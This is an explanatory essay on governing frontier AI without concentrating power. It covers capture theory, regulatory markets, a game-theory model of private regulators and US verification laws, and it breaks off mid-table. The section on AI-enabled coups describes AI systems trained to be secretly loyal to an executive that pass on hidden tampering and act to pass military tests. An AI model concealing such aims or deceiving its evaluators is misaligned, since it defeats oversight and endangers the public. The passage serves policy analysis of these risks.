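# Regulating AI without concentrating power in one regulator or one company

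## Why both a single regulator and a single company are feared

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws, agencies and private arrangements meant to control the risks of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Those risks include misuse, such as in cyber-attacks or weapons design, and the loss of human control over the models. Companies that train these models are called frontier developers, and legal definitions of the term use thresholds for computing power, revenue or spending.

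Any arrangement for overseeing AI companies also distributes power. If oversight is weak, the executives of a few firms decide what to build, how much risk is acceptable and who may use the result. Strong oversight lets an agency approve, inspect or stop models, which gives the agency and whoever controls it influence over a technology that may determine economic and military strength.

An essay in the online law journal Just Security describes how AI development had shifted towards private companies by the early 2020s. In 2014 universities released most machine-learning models. In 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. The US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence in 2021, about as much as Google spent on its DeepMind laboratory. Governments worried more about driving innovation abroad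 than about regulating too little. The essay calls it the tragedy of AI governance that those with the most leverage to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so.

### Seven powers

"Control over AI" covers several powers, and a proposal can transfer one without the others. Seven are worth distinguishing.

1. Setting goals: deciding what level of risk the public will accept, for example that no released model may give serious help to someone building a biological weapon.
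2. Writing technical rules: turning a goal into tests, thresholds and required safeguards. Rules can be drafted to suit the companies that already meet them.
3. Inspecting: getting at models, records and staff to find out what a developer actually does. An inspector learns trade secrets, and may also look away.
4. Approving release: deciding whether a new model may go into use. This power can keep a dangerous model off the market, or a rival.
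5. Stopping a model: suspending or restricting one that people already rely on, possibly within hours.
6. Punishing: fining a developer, withdrawing its licence or taking it to court.
7. Owning or directing the model: deciding what it learns to do, who may use it at full strength, and for what.

Owning a model gives a different kind of power from inspecting or licensing it. An inspector or a licensing agency has power over the developer, whereas whoever directs the model can use its abilities. A scheme could divide inspection and approval among a dozen bodies and still leave one chief executive or minister in control of the most capable system in the country.

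### The fear of concentrated power

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how power could concentrate in either companies or states. Companies can build on self-reinforcing advantages in data and computing, while states, both democratic and authoritarian, can build on automated surveillance and administration. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines models that companies use internally before, or instead of, selling them. Such models could give a company intelligence analysis and cyberweapons as good as those only states once had, without any of the democratic checks that bind a state. A company could also gain power without intending to seize it, because a government that depends on one company's AI for critical strategic work has already given up some of its power.

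Leads in technology usually fade, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a mathematical reason why a lead in AI might last. Suppose two groups follow the same growth curve f, with one of them a fixed time d ahead. The leader's advantage at time t is the ratio f(t + d) / f(t). Under ordinary exponential growth, that ratio stays constant. If output doubles every year, a group one year ahead always has twice the output of the other. If the growth rate itself keeps rising, the ratio rises too, and the laggard falls further behind even if it makes no mistakes. Once output grows tenfold in a year, the same one-year lead means ten times the output. The argument depends on growth becoming faster than exponential, which is a forecast about how AI will affect research and production.

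*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, gives the most detailed account of what someone might do with such a lead. Even dictators have long been restrained by their need for soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse an order, leak it or go on strike. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but coup attempts are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. The report describes three ways advanced AI could remove this restraint.

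In the simplest case, AI systems replace soldiers and civil servants and obey one person. This can happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of the report's scenarios, a military hurriedly buys robots during a confrontation with a rival power and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority when the two conflict. Scrutiny might catch the flaw, but the head of state has a legitimate claim to command the armed forces, and it is hard to specify what a machine should do when courts and presidents disagree about what is legal.

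With hidden loyalty, the most likely culprit is a company executive. A chief executive whose engineers are mostly AI systems could order them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Each generation would do the same to the next, until one designed or ran military equipment. When the armed forces tested what they were buying, the tampering would be several generations old, and the system would be acting to pass the tests. Researchers have built small demonstrations of models that conceal an aim they were trained to have. Forethought concedes that such deception was still basic and easy to discover in 2025, and that detection methods will improve too. It worries that auditors will have weaker AI than the company they audit, or too little access to the model's internals and training data.

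The third mechanism is exclusive access to abilities such as hacking, weapons design and political strategy. If many people have these abilities, they can check one another. Forethought expects the number of leading developers to shrink, since training costs keep rising, a company that automates AI research may get far ahead of its rivals, and governments may merge projects for security. It also expects access to narrow inside each company, as AI replaces the researchers who now need to work with the strongest models. As evidence that few firms led the field in April 2025, it cited the fact that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held first place on GPQA Diamond, a test of very hard science questions. This measure leaves out companies close behind, so it is better evidence of who leads than of how many companies could build something dangerous.

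Forethought's whole argument concerns AI well beyond what existed when it was published, and replacement and hidden loyalty also require governments or armies to deploy the systems widely. The evidence is scenarios and the history of ordinary coups. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe, and that any such warning must also explain how influence turns harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Forethought meets this requirement by arguing that correction depended on people who could refuse, and that those people would no longer be there.

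Forethought names heads of state and military officials alongside company executives as the most likely plotters, so a powerful public agency would not necessarily solve the problem. It asks governments to oversee frontier developers more closely, but also to avoid merging development into one project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. One such risk is that spreading the strongest models widely may put them within reach of terrorists and hostile states, which is the main argument for keeping them in few hands. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* treats neither wide distribution nor concentration as safe in itself.

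### Capture and accountability

Even without a coup, a regulator can fail by coming to serve the companies it oversees. The economist George Stigler made the classic case for this in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), writing that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. His reasoning starts from the state's power to coerce, which no company has. An industry could ask the state for cash, but a subsidy attracts newcomers who then want a share, so the industry does better to ask the state to keep newcomers out.

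One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, whose permission US airlines needed to operate between states. The board had not let any new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938. According to an account from the Hoover Institution, large carriers such as American and Delta wanted competitors kept out, and the board kept them out. A regulator that approved new AI models would have the same kind of power. Just Security suspects that the largest AI companies call for regulation partly because they hope for friendly rules that raise their rivals' costs.

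Economists now call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article never used the phrase. His "as a rule" is also disputed; an article in ProMarket calls it an overclaim and lists it first among his weaknesses. Stigler's own statistics leave room for doubt. He found that in the early 1930s American states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them and where railways had less to fear from them, which fits his theory. But states with better roads also allowed heavier trucks, and he had included road quality to represent public concern about highway damage.

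Carleton University's *Regulatory Capture* gives a stricter definition, from Carpenter and Moss in 2014. Regulation is captured when it is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent or action. A single lenient decision or an honest mistake would not qualify. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, also by Carpenter and Moss, stresses that capture varies in degree and kind between agencies, and that the evidence for it has long been weaker than the theory. Capture is therefore a danger to design against, but it does not prove that public regulation must fail.

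Regulatory capture can happen without bribery. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews several channels, including officials who move between the agency and the industry, lobbying that works by supplying information, and outright pressure. Its central model has three tiers, which in the standard version are a legislature, an agency and a firm. The firm knows its own costs, the agency may find them out, and the legislature depends on what the agency reports. The firm therefore gains whenever the agency withholds what it finds, and has a reason to reward the agency for doing so. Frontier AI fits this pattern well because developers run new models internally for months before the public sees them.

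Private overseers are open to the same influence. Credit rating agencies are companies that grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators used these grades to decide, among other things, how much capital a bank must hold. Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017) note in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* that the agencies earned enormous profits, and that many observers thought they had favoured private interests and failed spectacularly.

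Accountability is the duty of a power-holder to explain its decisions to someone who can judge, correct or remove it. An agency can be free from capture and still lack accountability. Regulators could judge the credit rating agencies but could hardly remove them. Kruck (2017), in *Asymmetry in Empowering and Disempowering Private Intermediaries*, studied US attempts to strip the agencies of their official role after the financial crisis. Regulators had few substitutes because they hadn't used their own capacity for decades, and investors kept relying on the ratings anyway. Kruck concludes that power is harder to take back from a private body the stronger that body was at the start, the more authority it received and the longer the state relied on it. He presents this as an interpretation of one case and asks for further tests, but he expects the effect to be stronger in technical fields that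 change fast, and AI is one of those.

### Regulator, intermediary and target

Abbott and colleagues offer a model that helps show where such failures occur. It adds an intermediary to the usual picture of one party making rules and another obeying them. A regulator (R) works through the intermediary (I) to change the behaviour of a target (T), or R → I → T. For AI, the target is the frontier developer, and the intermediary might be an auditor, an insurer or an industry body. Regulators use intermediaries because these bodies have something the state lacks, which may be staff and access on the ground, expertise, independence or legitimacy among those affected.

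With three parties, capture means that one dominates another and restricts its freedom to do its job. This can happen in four ways. The target may dominate the regulator, as the airlines did. The target may also dominate the intermediary, most easily when it pays the intermediary and can switch to another. An intermediary that knows more than the regulator may steer it, for example by pressing for rules that create demand for the intermediary's own services; inspection firms prefer checks they can do on paper because those are cheaper. Finally, the regulator may dominate the intermediary, which can keep a private body honest but can also leave it giving the appearance of action without exercising independent judgement.

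Whether a third-party verifier makes capture harder depends on its relationship with the regulator and the developer. Capture is difficult when a developer must win over both the regulator and the verifier, particularly if the two watch each other, but a developer that can choose among competing verifiers needs to win over only one of them. *Enriching the RIT framework* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal) therefore emphasizes how intermediaries are selected, and by whom. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats certain AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, and calls for checks and balances among all four.

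Six designs for dividing the seven powers have serious supporters. In a regulatory market, government sets the required outcomes and licenses competing private regulators, from which developers must buy oversight. A supervised industry body writes and enforces rules for its own members under a public agency, as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does for American securities brokers. Under a limited public authority, the state keeps the power to give approvals and issue emergency orders, but courts, legislators and fixed procedures restrain its use. Compulsory insurance requires developers to insure against the harm they might cause, which gives insurers a reason to inspect them and charge riskier ones more. A joint project puts development under the shared control of several governments or companies, and is the only one of the six that starts by dividing ownership. Internal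 checks leave ownership unchanged and place people inside the company, such as outside evaluators with standing access, who can see what its leaders are doing and object.

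## Governments license competing private regulators

In a regulatory market, AI companies must hire a government-licensed private regulator. The idea comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) sets out an early version, which they first circulated in December 2019, when both had ties to OpenAI. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) is their fullest account. Clark works for a company that the scheme would regulate, so the parts that depend on such companies behaving well deserve a close look.

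### Two deficits

Hadfield and Clark start from two failings they see in Western AI regulation. One, which they call a technical deficit, is that the law doesn't specify in any detail what AI systems must do. Toy safety rules are more precise. In Canada, a soft toy fails its safety test if the fabric, held at 45 degrees, ignites within one second of touching a flame and the flame travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. AI laws and guidelines call for systems that are fair, robust or explainable, but there are many statistical measures of fairness, and no system can satisfy them all at once. The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but it doesn't specify how to measure those risks or how much of each is acceptable.

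Hiring more engineers into government would only partly help. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that earlier technologies mostly rested on public science or published patents, and that regulators could test a product themselves, for example by buying a car and crashing it. A few companies hold most of the knowledge about frontier models as trade secrets. Training such a model costs tens of millions of dollars, so academic researchers can't build their own to experiment on. Someone who tests a model only by sending it questions can't see which filters shaped the answers or whether the company changed the model afterwards.

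China is a partial counterexample, since its government has evidently been able to write precise requirements quickly. Under a 2024 Chinese standard, developers must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first bank and no more than 5% of the second. Hadfield and Clark reply that nobody yet knows how these rules affect the quality and cost of the systems. A fixed list of questions is also a poor guide to unforeseen dangers.

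The other failing, the democratic deficit, arises because Western governments try to fill the technical gap by leaving the details to private standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). These bodies' committees consist mostly of engineers employed by the companies that will use the standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the fourteen AI standards that ISO had produced by the summer of 2022, under a licence that forbade them to share the documents.

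Their objection would stand even if the committees were open to everyone. In 1836 a private body, the Franklin Institute, developed safety standards for steam boilers, which had been exploding on riverboats. It needed no democratic mandate, because everyone agreed that boilers shouldn't explode. But people disagree about how much a hiring program may favour one group over another, and democracies settle such disputes through legislators, courts and public agencies. Standards bodies haven't closed the technical gap either. Under ISO's main standard for managing AI, a business chooses its own objectives, such as "fairness", and documents how it pursues them. AI companies' own safety work is technically far more advanced, but their managers and boards decide what level of safety is enough.

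Hadfield and Clark favor a market because regulators will need tools as sophisticated as the AI they oversee, and somebody has to pay for inventing them. They cite a 2024 estimate from Georgetown University that only 2% of AI research concerns safety. If the law guaranteed customers for private regulators, investors could back several rival methods and let some fail, and engineers at AI companies could leave to found regulatory firms. They argue that government engineers have neither the incentives nor the support to innovate in this way: "This is just not what the public sector is good at." They offer little evidence for this broad claim, and the United Kingdom has set up a state institute to develop tests for frontier models. But their argument for more investment doesn't depend on that claim, because private regulators could add to what governments build.

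### From outcome to licence

The government first chooses an outcome, which can be a number or a principle. It might require self-driving cars to have fewer accidents than human drivers, or hiring software to produce no disparity that would break anti-discrimination law. Keeping this choice with public bodies is how the scheme is supposed to fix the democratic deficit.

Private organisations, for-profit or not, then apply for licences to regulate in that field. Each applicant must show that its methods achieve the outcome, and government licenses several so that they compete. The law requires each AI company to sign a contract with one of the licensed regulators. The regulator gets its authority partly from that contract and partly from government, which authorises it to impose requirements and collect fines.

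A licensed regulator largely decides for itself how to regulate. It can write rules, inspect and punish, as a public agency would. Hadfield and Clark hope it will also build new technology. A regulator of banks, for example, might require its clients to let software sample their transactions and check how their AI systems perform.

Government audits the regulators by their results. It could count the crashes among cars that each regulator oversees, check a random sample of bank transactions for money laundering, or try to break into drones that a regulator has approved as secure. It may restrict, suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short. That threat works only if other licensed regulators can take on the regulator's clients.

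Under ordinary performance-based regulation, government sets a target and the company decides how to reach it. A regulatory market gives that decision to a licensed private regulator. Of the seven powers over AI, government still sets goals, private regulators write the technical rules and inspect companies, and both can punish. Ownership of the models doesn't change. The scheme itself includes no power to stop a model's use in an emergency. For that, Hadfield proposes a separate national register of frontier models, which commercial customers would have to check before using one. Government could quickly halt a model's use by suspending its registration.

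### Competing on price but not on strictness

Every licensed regulator must achieve the outcome that government has set. This requirement is meant to stop companies, which may choose and switch regulators, from picking the most lenient one. Regulators then compete only on cost and method. Suppose two firms regulate self-driving cars, and both keep crashes below the legal limit. One sends inspectors, while the other analyses driving data at half the price. Car makers will move to the cheaper firm, and crashes will stay below the limit.

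This reasoning holds as far as government can measure the outcome. Car crashes are frequent enough to count, but biological attacks are so rare that a careless regulator's record could look as clean as a careful one's for years. A regulator could then test less and charge less without anyone noticing. To catch this, government would have to judge the tests themselves, which takes the expertise it lacks. Hadfield and Clark accept that the scheme only eases the problem of recruiting technical experts into government, and that it can't supply the political will to regulate. They cite the credit rating agencies and Boeing as warnings of what happens when governments neglect oversight.

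In April 2024 Hadfield took the proposal to a workshop of 33 experts at the University of Toronto. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?*, participants found that government capacity, a system of licensing and insurance, and pilot projects were missing. The institute argues that the idea is already more than theory, citing the Canadian telecoms company TELUS, which had Armilla AI evaluate a customer-service tool. The example shows that companies will buy outside testing, but it doesn't test whether a regulatory market would work, because the institute's account mentions no licence, government target or obligation to buy.

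### Testing models for help with bioweapons

Hadfield and Clark's most detailed example for frontier AI concerns red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. The aim is to reduce the risk that someone uses a model to build a biological weapon.

The government would first announce when it expects to license red-teaming firms and when every frontier developer must have a paid contract with one. A licensing agency made up of experts would then judge applicants against a general principle: their testing must justify high confidence that even state-of-the-art attacks couldn't get a model to make terrorists or other non-state groups better able to produce dangerous toxins. At first, the experts would decide case by case what counts as high confidence or state of the art. They would re-examine licensed firms often and, over time, turn the principle into more specific or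 numerical requirements.

Some of the firms already exist. METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits, have tested models for AI developers, and Anthropic hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific in 2023 to study whether its models could speed up work on biological weapons. Hadfield and Clark expect a licensing scheme would help such groups raise donations or become companies with investors.

The example also shows how much of the political choice can be left to experts. A legislature that asks for "high confidence" leaves the agency to decide how much risk to accept. Hadfield has since suggested a clearer outcome: a model must not raise the risk of a non-state actor developing a bioweapon above the risk from existing methods and tools without AI. This gives testers a baseline. They could, for instance, give the same task to people with and without the model. They would still need a rule for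 how large a difference counts, which an elected government could set.

### Seven regulators in three countries

Companies that use AI operate across borders, and governments rarely agree on common rules. An effort to harmonise medical device regulation began in 1992 and had failed after twenty years, largely because countries couldn't coordinate changes to their laws. Hadfield and Clark propose that countries share regulators instead of rules. In their imagined example, seven private firms use three different methods to check whether facial recognition works equally well for different demographic groups, and each country licenses the firms it trusts.

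| Regulators | Method | Canada | Japan | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Check that the training data represent the population | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4, 5 and 6 | Run statistical tests on the system in use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | Ask panels of people, like juries, to judge test cases | Yes | No | Yes |

A company that hires Regulator 1 can sell in Canada and Japan, and one that hires Regulator 4 can sell in all three countries. Regulator 7's clients need a second regulator, such as Regulator 6, to sell in Japan. Each country may also set its own demographic targets, which the regulator has to apply there. Companies thus deal with one or two regulators instead of three governments, and each country still decides which regulators to trust.

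Smaller countries could benefit most, since they could rely on regulators that larger ones had already examined. They would also come under pressure from companies to license particular regulators. Hadfield and Clark expect that a company already using one private regulator might lobby Japan to license that regulator, to save the cost of using a second. A country can refuse, but this may be hard if it needs the company's product.

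### A model of the regulators' incentives

Even a licensed regulator might do as little as it can get away with. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses evolutionary game theory to examine when private regulators would invest in good detection. In such models, players occasionally try new strategies and copy those that have done better for others. The journal version (Bova et al., 2024) describes the private firms as auditors.

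The model has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, with a government outside the game that decides how to reward the regulators. Each regulator first chooses to be high or low quality. High quality costs 1 unit more and, in the main runs, gives a regulator a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company. A low-quality regulator never catches one. Companies see which kind of regulator they face before acting. They can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when their regulator is high quality.

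Companies then race in pairs to bring a new AI capability to market. An unsafe company works *s* times as fast as a safe one but runs a risk *r* of a disaster that wipes out its gains. If the regulator catches an unsafe company, that company must slow to half the speed of a safe one. In the main runs, the prize is worth 100 units per period of the race, and safety measures cost 1. Two safe companies can therefore each expect 100/2 − 1 = 49. A safe company that races an unsafe one under a poor regulator gets −1, because it pays for safety and loses. A good regulator has a 60% chance of catching the unsafe rival, which gives the safe company a two-thirds chance of winning and raises its expected payoff to 0.6 × 2/3 × 100 − 1 = 39.

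In the model, regulation is useful when companies would rush even though they would all be better off being safe. Two unsafe companies finish *s* times sooner than two safe ones, but each loses its gains to a disaster with probability *r*. Rushing leaves the two better off overall if *s*(1 − *r*) is greater than 1. Because each also wants to beat the other, companies without a regulator learn to be safe only when *s*(1 − *r*) is below about 1/3. Bova and colleagues call the range between these values the dilemma zone. Their main example has a speed advantage of 1.5 and a 60% risk of disaster, which gives 0.6 and puts it inside the zone.

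They compare two ways for government to reward regulators. A bounty pays a regulator only for catching unsafe companies. A "vigilant incentive" pays every regulator, but government takes the money back from any that missed an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2 units, their formulas give regulators the following net returns.

| How companies behave | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
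|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a good regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row matters most because companies in the dilemma zone do best by adapting to their regulator. Under bounties, a good regulator deters its clients from unsafe conduct, so it has no offenders to catch and loses its investment. Regulators learn to stop investing, and companies go back to being unsafe. A larger bounty wouldn't help, since a regulator with no offenders would still earn nothing. Vigilant incentives reward the regulator for deterrence, and safe conduct spreads in most of the dilemma zone. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being a good regulator.

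Safe conduct can also lapse. If companies become safe whatever their regulator does, the top row applies, and a regulator earns 1.2 by slacking but only 0.2 by staying alert. Regulators then grow careless, and unsafe companies return. Bova and colleagues also warn against indirect bounties, such as a system that rates regulators as more trustworthy the more violations they report.

In the model, a public regulator that detects as well as private ones and never slackens makes every company in the dilemma zone safe, which the market fails to do. Bova and colleagues still prefer the market, because such a regulator also slows companies down where haste would be worthwhile. Private regulators give up in those cases, as the middle row of the table shows.

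This advantage depends on how the model measures social welfare. The basic version counts the companies' combined gains but leaves out the harm a disaster would do to anyone else. Bova and colleagues give the example of language models with about a 50% risk of disaster (*r*) and a fourfold speed advantage (*s*). That gives *s*(1 − *r*) = 2, so haste counts as better for society despite the risk. When they add harm to outsiders equal to 20% of the benefit of having AI sooner, regulatory markets improve welfare much more, and unnecessary regulation matters less. But this also weakens the case for preferring private regulators to a public one, because that case relied on avoiding unnecessary regulation.

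Some of the assumptions also favour the market. The model matches companies with regulators, so no company can choose a lenient one, and it leaves out collusion and capture. Vigilant incentives also require government to discover unsafe companies that private regulators have missed. Bova and colleagues acknowledge this and regard public monitoring as essential. Their results are most useful as advice on how to pay private regulators once a government can check those regulators' work.

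### Private governance

Dean Ball, an American policy writer, proposed a voluntary variant in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A public body would license private organisations that set safety and security standards, and a developer could choose to have one of them certify it. In return, the developer would get a safe harbour from tort liability, so if a customer misused its model to hurt someone, the victim couldn't sue the developer for the harm. A developer that behaved recklessly or deceitfully would lose this protection, and the public body could withdraw the licence of a private organisation that neglected its duties.

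Hadfield and Clark would require every company within the law's scope to buy regulation from a private regulator. Ball would make certification voluntary and offer developers protection from lawsuits in return. A developer has reason to join if it expects the lawsuits it avoids to cost more than certification. A rich company whose product reaches millions of people has much to lose in a lawsuit, but a start-up with few assets has little to lose and so little reason to join, although its model may be just as dangerous. Developers also have less reason to join if courts are reluctant to hold them liable for what their customers do.

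A voluntary scheme is easier for legislators because they needn't ban uncertified models or decide in advance which companies must take part. Developers may also resist it less because it gives them something they want. But people harmed by misuse lose a claim against the party most able to pay, whereas requiring companies to buy regulatory services needn't affect those people's rights. Ball's design also does less about the democratic deficit. It lets the private organisations decide more of what risk is acceptable, while in a regulatory market government has to set the outcome. State legislators have since written bills that use private verifiers.

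### A market with a handful of customers

Hadfield and Clark concede that competition among regulators might fail if only two or three companies develop a particular type of AI. A regulator needs several clients to cover its costs, and it will stop improving its methods unless it risks losing some of them. Frontier AI is close to this case because only a handful of companies train the leading models.

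Suppose there are five developers and three regulators, two with two clients each and one with a single client. A regulator that loses a client then loses half or all of its income. Government is also in a weak position, because if it revokes one licence, the other two regulators must take on the work at short notice, and revoking a second licence leaves a monopoly. Small numbers also remove one of the scheme's main attractions. Hadfield and Clark note that government could watch five or ten regulators instead of, say, 1,000 AI companies. With five developers, it might have as many regulators to watch as companies.

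One proposed remedy is to limit each regulator's share of the market. With five developers and a cap of 40%, no regulator could have more than two clients, so there would have to be at least three regulators. The cap would prevent a monopoly, but it wouldn't provide the income needed to keep three regulators in business. It would also stop the best regulator from taking on a third developer, even if the government wanted it to.

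They also suggest rules that make it easier for developers to switch regulators. In a market with hundreds of clients, this puts useful pressure on slow or expensive regulators. With five clients, it also strengthens each developer's threat to leave. Easy switching is therefore safe only if a regulator fears the licensing agency more than it fears losing a client, and in such a small market the agency will hesitate to revoke licences.

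Global licensing is the most promising of Bova and colleagues' remedies for products such as facial recognition, which many companies in many countries could sell. It does much less for frontier models, because the same few developers sell them everywhere. A regulator licensed in Canada, Japan and the United States would still have those few developers as its clients. It would gain new clients if developers in China hired it, but the American and Chinese governments would then have to let the same firm examine models that each considers strategic. Bova and colleagues add that large economies are unlikely to enforce rules that disadvantage them against their rivals. They also note that their results assume regulators affect all companies equally.

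Private regulators could also spread some of their costs across other work, such as testing hiring software and medical systems, because Hadfield and Clark want to regulate companies that use AI as well as those that develop it. This would help less with specialised jobs such as bioweapon testing. Government could pay regulators directly, as in the vigilant scheme, or require each developer to hire two. Either measure might keep several frontier verifiers in business, but they would depend more on public money or legal compulsion than on competition. Hadfield and Clark count on competition to produce better methods, which is more likely where regulators serve the many companies that use AI than where they serve the few that build the most powerful models.

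## Laws and bills that use private verifiers

American legislators have been adapting the licensing idea since 2025. Most of their laws and bills call the private body an independent verification organisation (IVO). An IVO has a smaller role than a licensed regulator in Hadfield and Clark's scheme, because it assesses developers but can't fine them. The laws and bills differ mainly on whether a developer must use a verifier, who designates the verifier, who pays it, what it may see, and what legal effect its findings have.

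### California's SB 813

SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, began as a voluntary scheme much like Dean Ball's. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the version of 26 March 2025 required the Attorney General to designate at least one private "multistakeholder regulatory organization" to certify AI models and applications. Each organization applying for designation had to submit a plan for auditing developers, handling dangers such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons, and dealing with companies that broke the rules after certification. The Attorney General would judge the plan, the applicant's staff and the applicant's independence from the AI industry, but couldn't change the plan. A designation would last three years.

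SB 813 gave certified companies an affirmative defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. The defence would defeat a claim even if the company's carelessness had caused the harm, and it excluded only intentional misconduct. Ball would have denied protection to reckless developers too. The bill also protected businesses that used a certified product, even if they knew about its faults.

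The committee's main objection was that this shield would remove a reason to be careful. Its example was a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family couldn't recover damages from the developer or the car company, since neither intended the death. Companies using certified AI would even have a reason not to look for dangers, because not knowing about them would help show that any harm was unintentional.

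The committee also did not trust the certifiers to make up for the loss of lawsuits. Competing certifiers would be tempted to lower their standards to attract clients, and the worst penalty they faced was losing their designation. Each would audit its own independence from the industry and report the result to the Attorney General, who had no clear means of monitoring the certifiers. A coalition of consumer and children's groups added that a certificate would still protect a developer even after the Attorney General had begun to remove the certifier.

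The worry about falling standards applies more strongly to SB 813 than to Hadfield and Clark's proposal, because the bill set no measurable outcome. It required only "acceptable mitigation of risk" and did not define the phrase.

The committee also noted that the bill's sponsor was Fathom, an organisation that hoped to become a certifier. Fathom estimated that only a handful of bodies had the expertise to qualify. Abbott and colleagues had warned about intermediaries that lobby for a market for their own services.

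Industry groups opposed the bill too, for different reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce said terms such as "heightened care" were vague and doubted that the Attorney General's office had the technical knowledge to choose certifiers. TechNet, a trade group, wanted the state to rely on established standards bodies such as ISO, whose committees Hadfield and Clark criticise as the industry's own. A group of academics and AI policy experts supported the bill, arguing that the technology changes too unpredictably for a traditional agency and that outside experts could adapt their standards faster while still answering to government.

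McNerney agreed to weaken the bill's liability protection. Under the April 2025 amendments, a court would presume that the developer of a certified product had taken due care, but an injured person could rebut that presumption with evidence. Businesses that only used the product would no longer be protected. The Attorney General would also write conflict-of-interest rules and require certifiers to disclose their income from certification.

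Governor Gavin Newsom signed a far more modest law, SB 813, on 9 September 2026. The Senate had accepted the last Assembly amendments by 37 votes to none on 30 August, and some commentary from before that vote says the bill failed. The law gives the work to the existing Government Operations Agency. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) includes the enacted text, but its summary wrongly describes a new state AI commission.

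By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs and set up procedures for suspending them. The grounds it must consider include conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and cybersecurity lapses. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, which partly meets the industry's complaint about exclusion. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The law sets no date for designating the first IVO.

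No company has to hire an auditor. The certificate and the presumption of due care are also gone. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an auditor followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". In the committee's self-driving example, the pedestrian's family could now sue the developer and the car company in the ordinary way, and the court could weigh the audit along with the other evidence. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued in 2025 that courts could already consider such audits, so the developer gains little. An audit could even hurt the developer's case, for example if the auditor found a fault that the developer then ignored.

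The law gives IVOs no right to see anything, so a developer that volunteers for verification can decide what to show them. Every IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature, but only on its methods, its governance and funding, and changes to its application. It doesn't have to report its findings about any model.

*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, an announcement from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls SB 813 the first law of its kind in the nation and describes its framework as voluntary and flexible. A developer's main reason to take part is probably that a good assessment may win the trust of customers and of officials who buy software, an incentive the California Senate Judiciary Committee had suggested in place of immunity. A good assessment could matter to a hospital choosing between two suppliers, but a developer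 that expects a bad assessment doesn't have this reason to ask for one.

### Registers, pilots and annual audits

The April 2025 version of AB 1405, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required the Government Operations Agency to enrol AI auditors and keep a directory where companies could find them. Enrolled auditors could have carried out audits that other laws or regulations required. The bill was before the Assembly Appropriations Committee at the time.

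A register of this kind doesn't require anyone to undergo an audit, but legislators could use it in a later law that does. The final SB 813 has a similar structure. It puts the same agency in charge and defines a "covered AI audit" as one that checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If California later makes such audits compulsory for frontier developers, it could have the designated IVOs conduct them.

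Connecticut plans a pilot for up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), and Virginia plans a study. Illinois's SB 315 instead requires annual audits starting in 2028. A pilot can show whether verifiers can do the work before anyone relies on them, but only a legal requirement guarantees them customers.

### Compulsory verification in the FRONTIER Act

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, Illinois's frontier bill had already passed when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft included independent verification organizations (IVOs). On 23 July 2026, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill based on it, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925). The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and companies in the higher tiers also have all the duties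 of the lower ones.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
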